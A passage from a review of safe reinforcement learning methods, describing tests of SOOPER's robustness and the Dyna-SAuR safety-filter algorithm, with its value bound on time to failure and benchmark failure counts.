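To test other kinds of noise, Wendl and colleagues added to every action a random amount drawn uniformly from an interval of up to ±0.25. This is a substantial disturbance because actions range from −1 to 1, and the priors had trained without it. SOOPER remained safe on all five tasks without a drop in performance. The proofs don't cover this kind of noise, which is neither Gaussian nor simply added to the next state.

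Finally, they kept the rule for switching to the prior but trained the policy with CRPO on the costs themselves, instead of in a stopped MDP. This version was also safe during learning, but it learned more slowly than SOOPER and earned less reward on every task. This suggests that the switching rule protects the agent in the real process and that the stopped MDP helps it learn. SOOPER also adds little computation, processing about as many steps per second as the other model-based methods.

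### Counting every failure

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) consider limits on expected cost too weak for some tasks, such as collision avoidance, as do Sootla and colleagues. The paper's algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, needs no safe prior policy. It starts from recorded data and a definition of failure, and learns a safety filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest one the filter classifies as safe.

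The filter learns in a stopped MDP of its own. A simulated episode ends when the agent fails or enters a region where the learned model is too uncertain. Until then the filter earns 1 per step, and at the stop it receives $-1/(1-\gamma)$. If the stop comes at step $\tau$, the filter's value is

$$Q = \mathbb{E}\Big(\frac{1-\gamma^{\tau}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma^{\tau}}{1-\gamma}\Big) = \frac{1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}(\gamma^{\tau})}{1-\gamma}$$

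The value therefore gives a lower bound on the expected time to a stop:

$$\mathbb{E}(\tau) \ge \log_{\gamma}\Big(\frac{1-(1-\gamma)\,Q}{2}\Big)$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a value of 90 out of a possible 100 means that the expected time before a stop is at least 298 steps. The filter gets no extra reward for risky behaviour, so any terminal reward below $1/(1-\gamma)$ would rank filters in the same order. In practice, a small penalty for restrictive filters keeps the filter from forbidding more actions than necessary. As new data reduce the model's uncertainty, the simulated episodes can run longer and the filter can allow more actions.

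Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cartpole that has to reach a goal at its physical limits and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six action variables. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, which limits expected cost; DH-RL, which learns a filter by direct interaction with a simulator; and Infoprop-Dyna, which has no safety mechanism. Over ten seeds per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any of the others. On the cartpole it failed at most once per seed. These counts exclude failures during the initial data collection. The two methods that could not learn from recorded data got an equally long warm-up, and failures during it were also excluded.

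Dyna-SAuR earned the most reward of the three safe learning methods on the cartpole and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker. Infoprop-Dyna earned more than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

Eisele and colleagues do not compare Dyna-SAuR with SOOPER, and the two cannot be ranked from the published results because the tasks differ and a count of failures is not comparable with an average cost. A count reveals a single bad run, but it gives a light touch and a violent crash the same weight. Dyna-SAuR also does not guarantee that failures will be rare, because its filter depends on the learned model being accurate wherever the model's estimated uncertainty is low.

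On the walker, Dyna-SAuR's reward stagnated after a strong start. Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method does not expand its region of certainty efficiently when there are many state variables. They suggest having the agent seek data that would improve its model, which is the purpose of SOOPER's uncertainty bonus.
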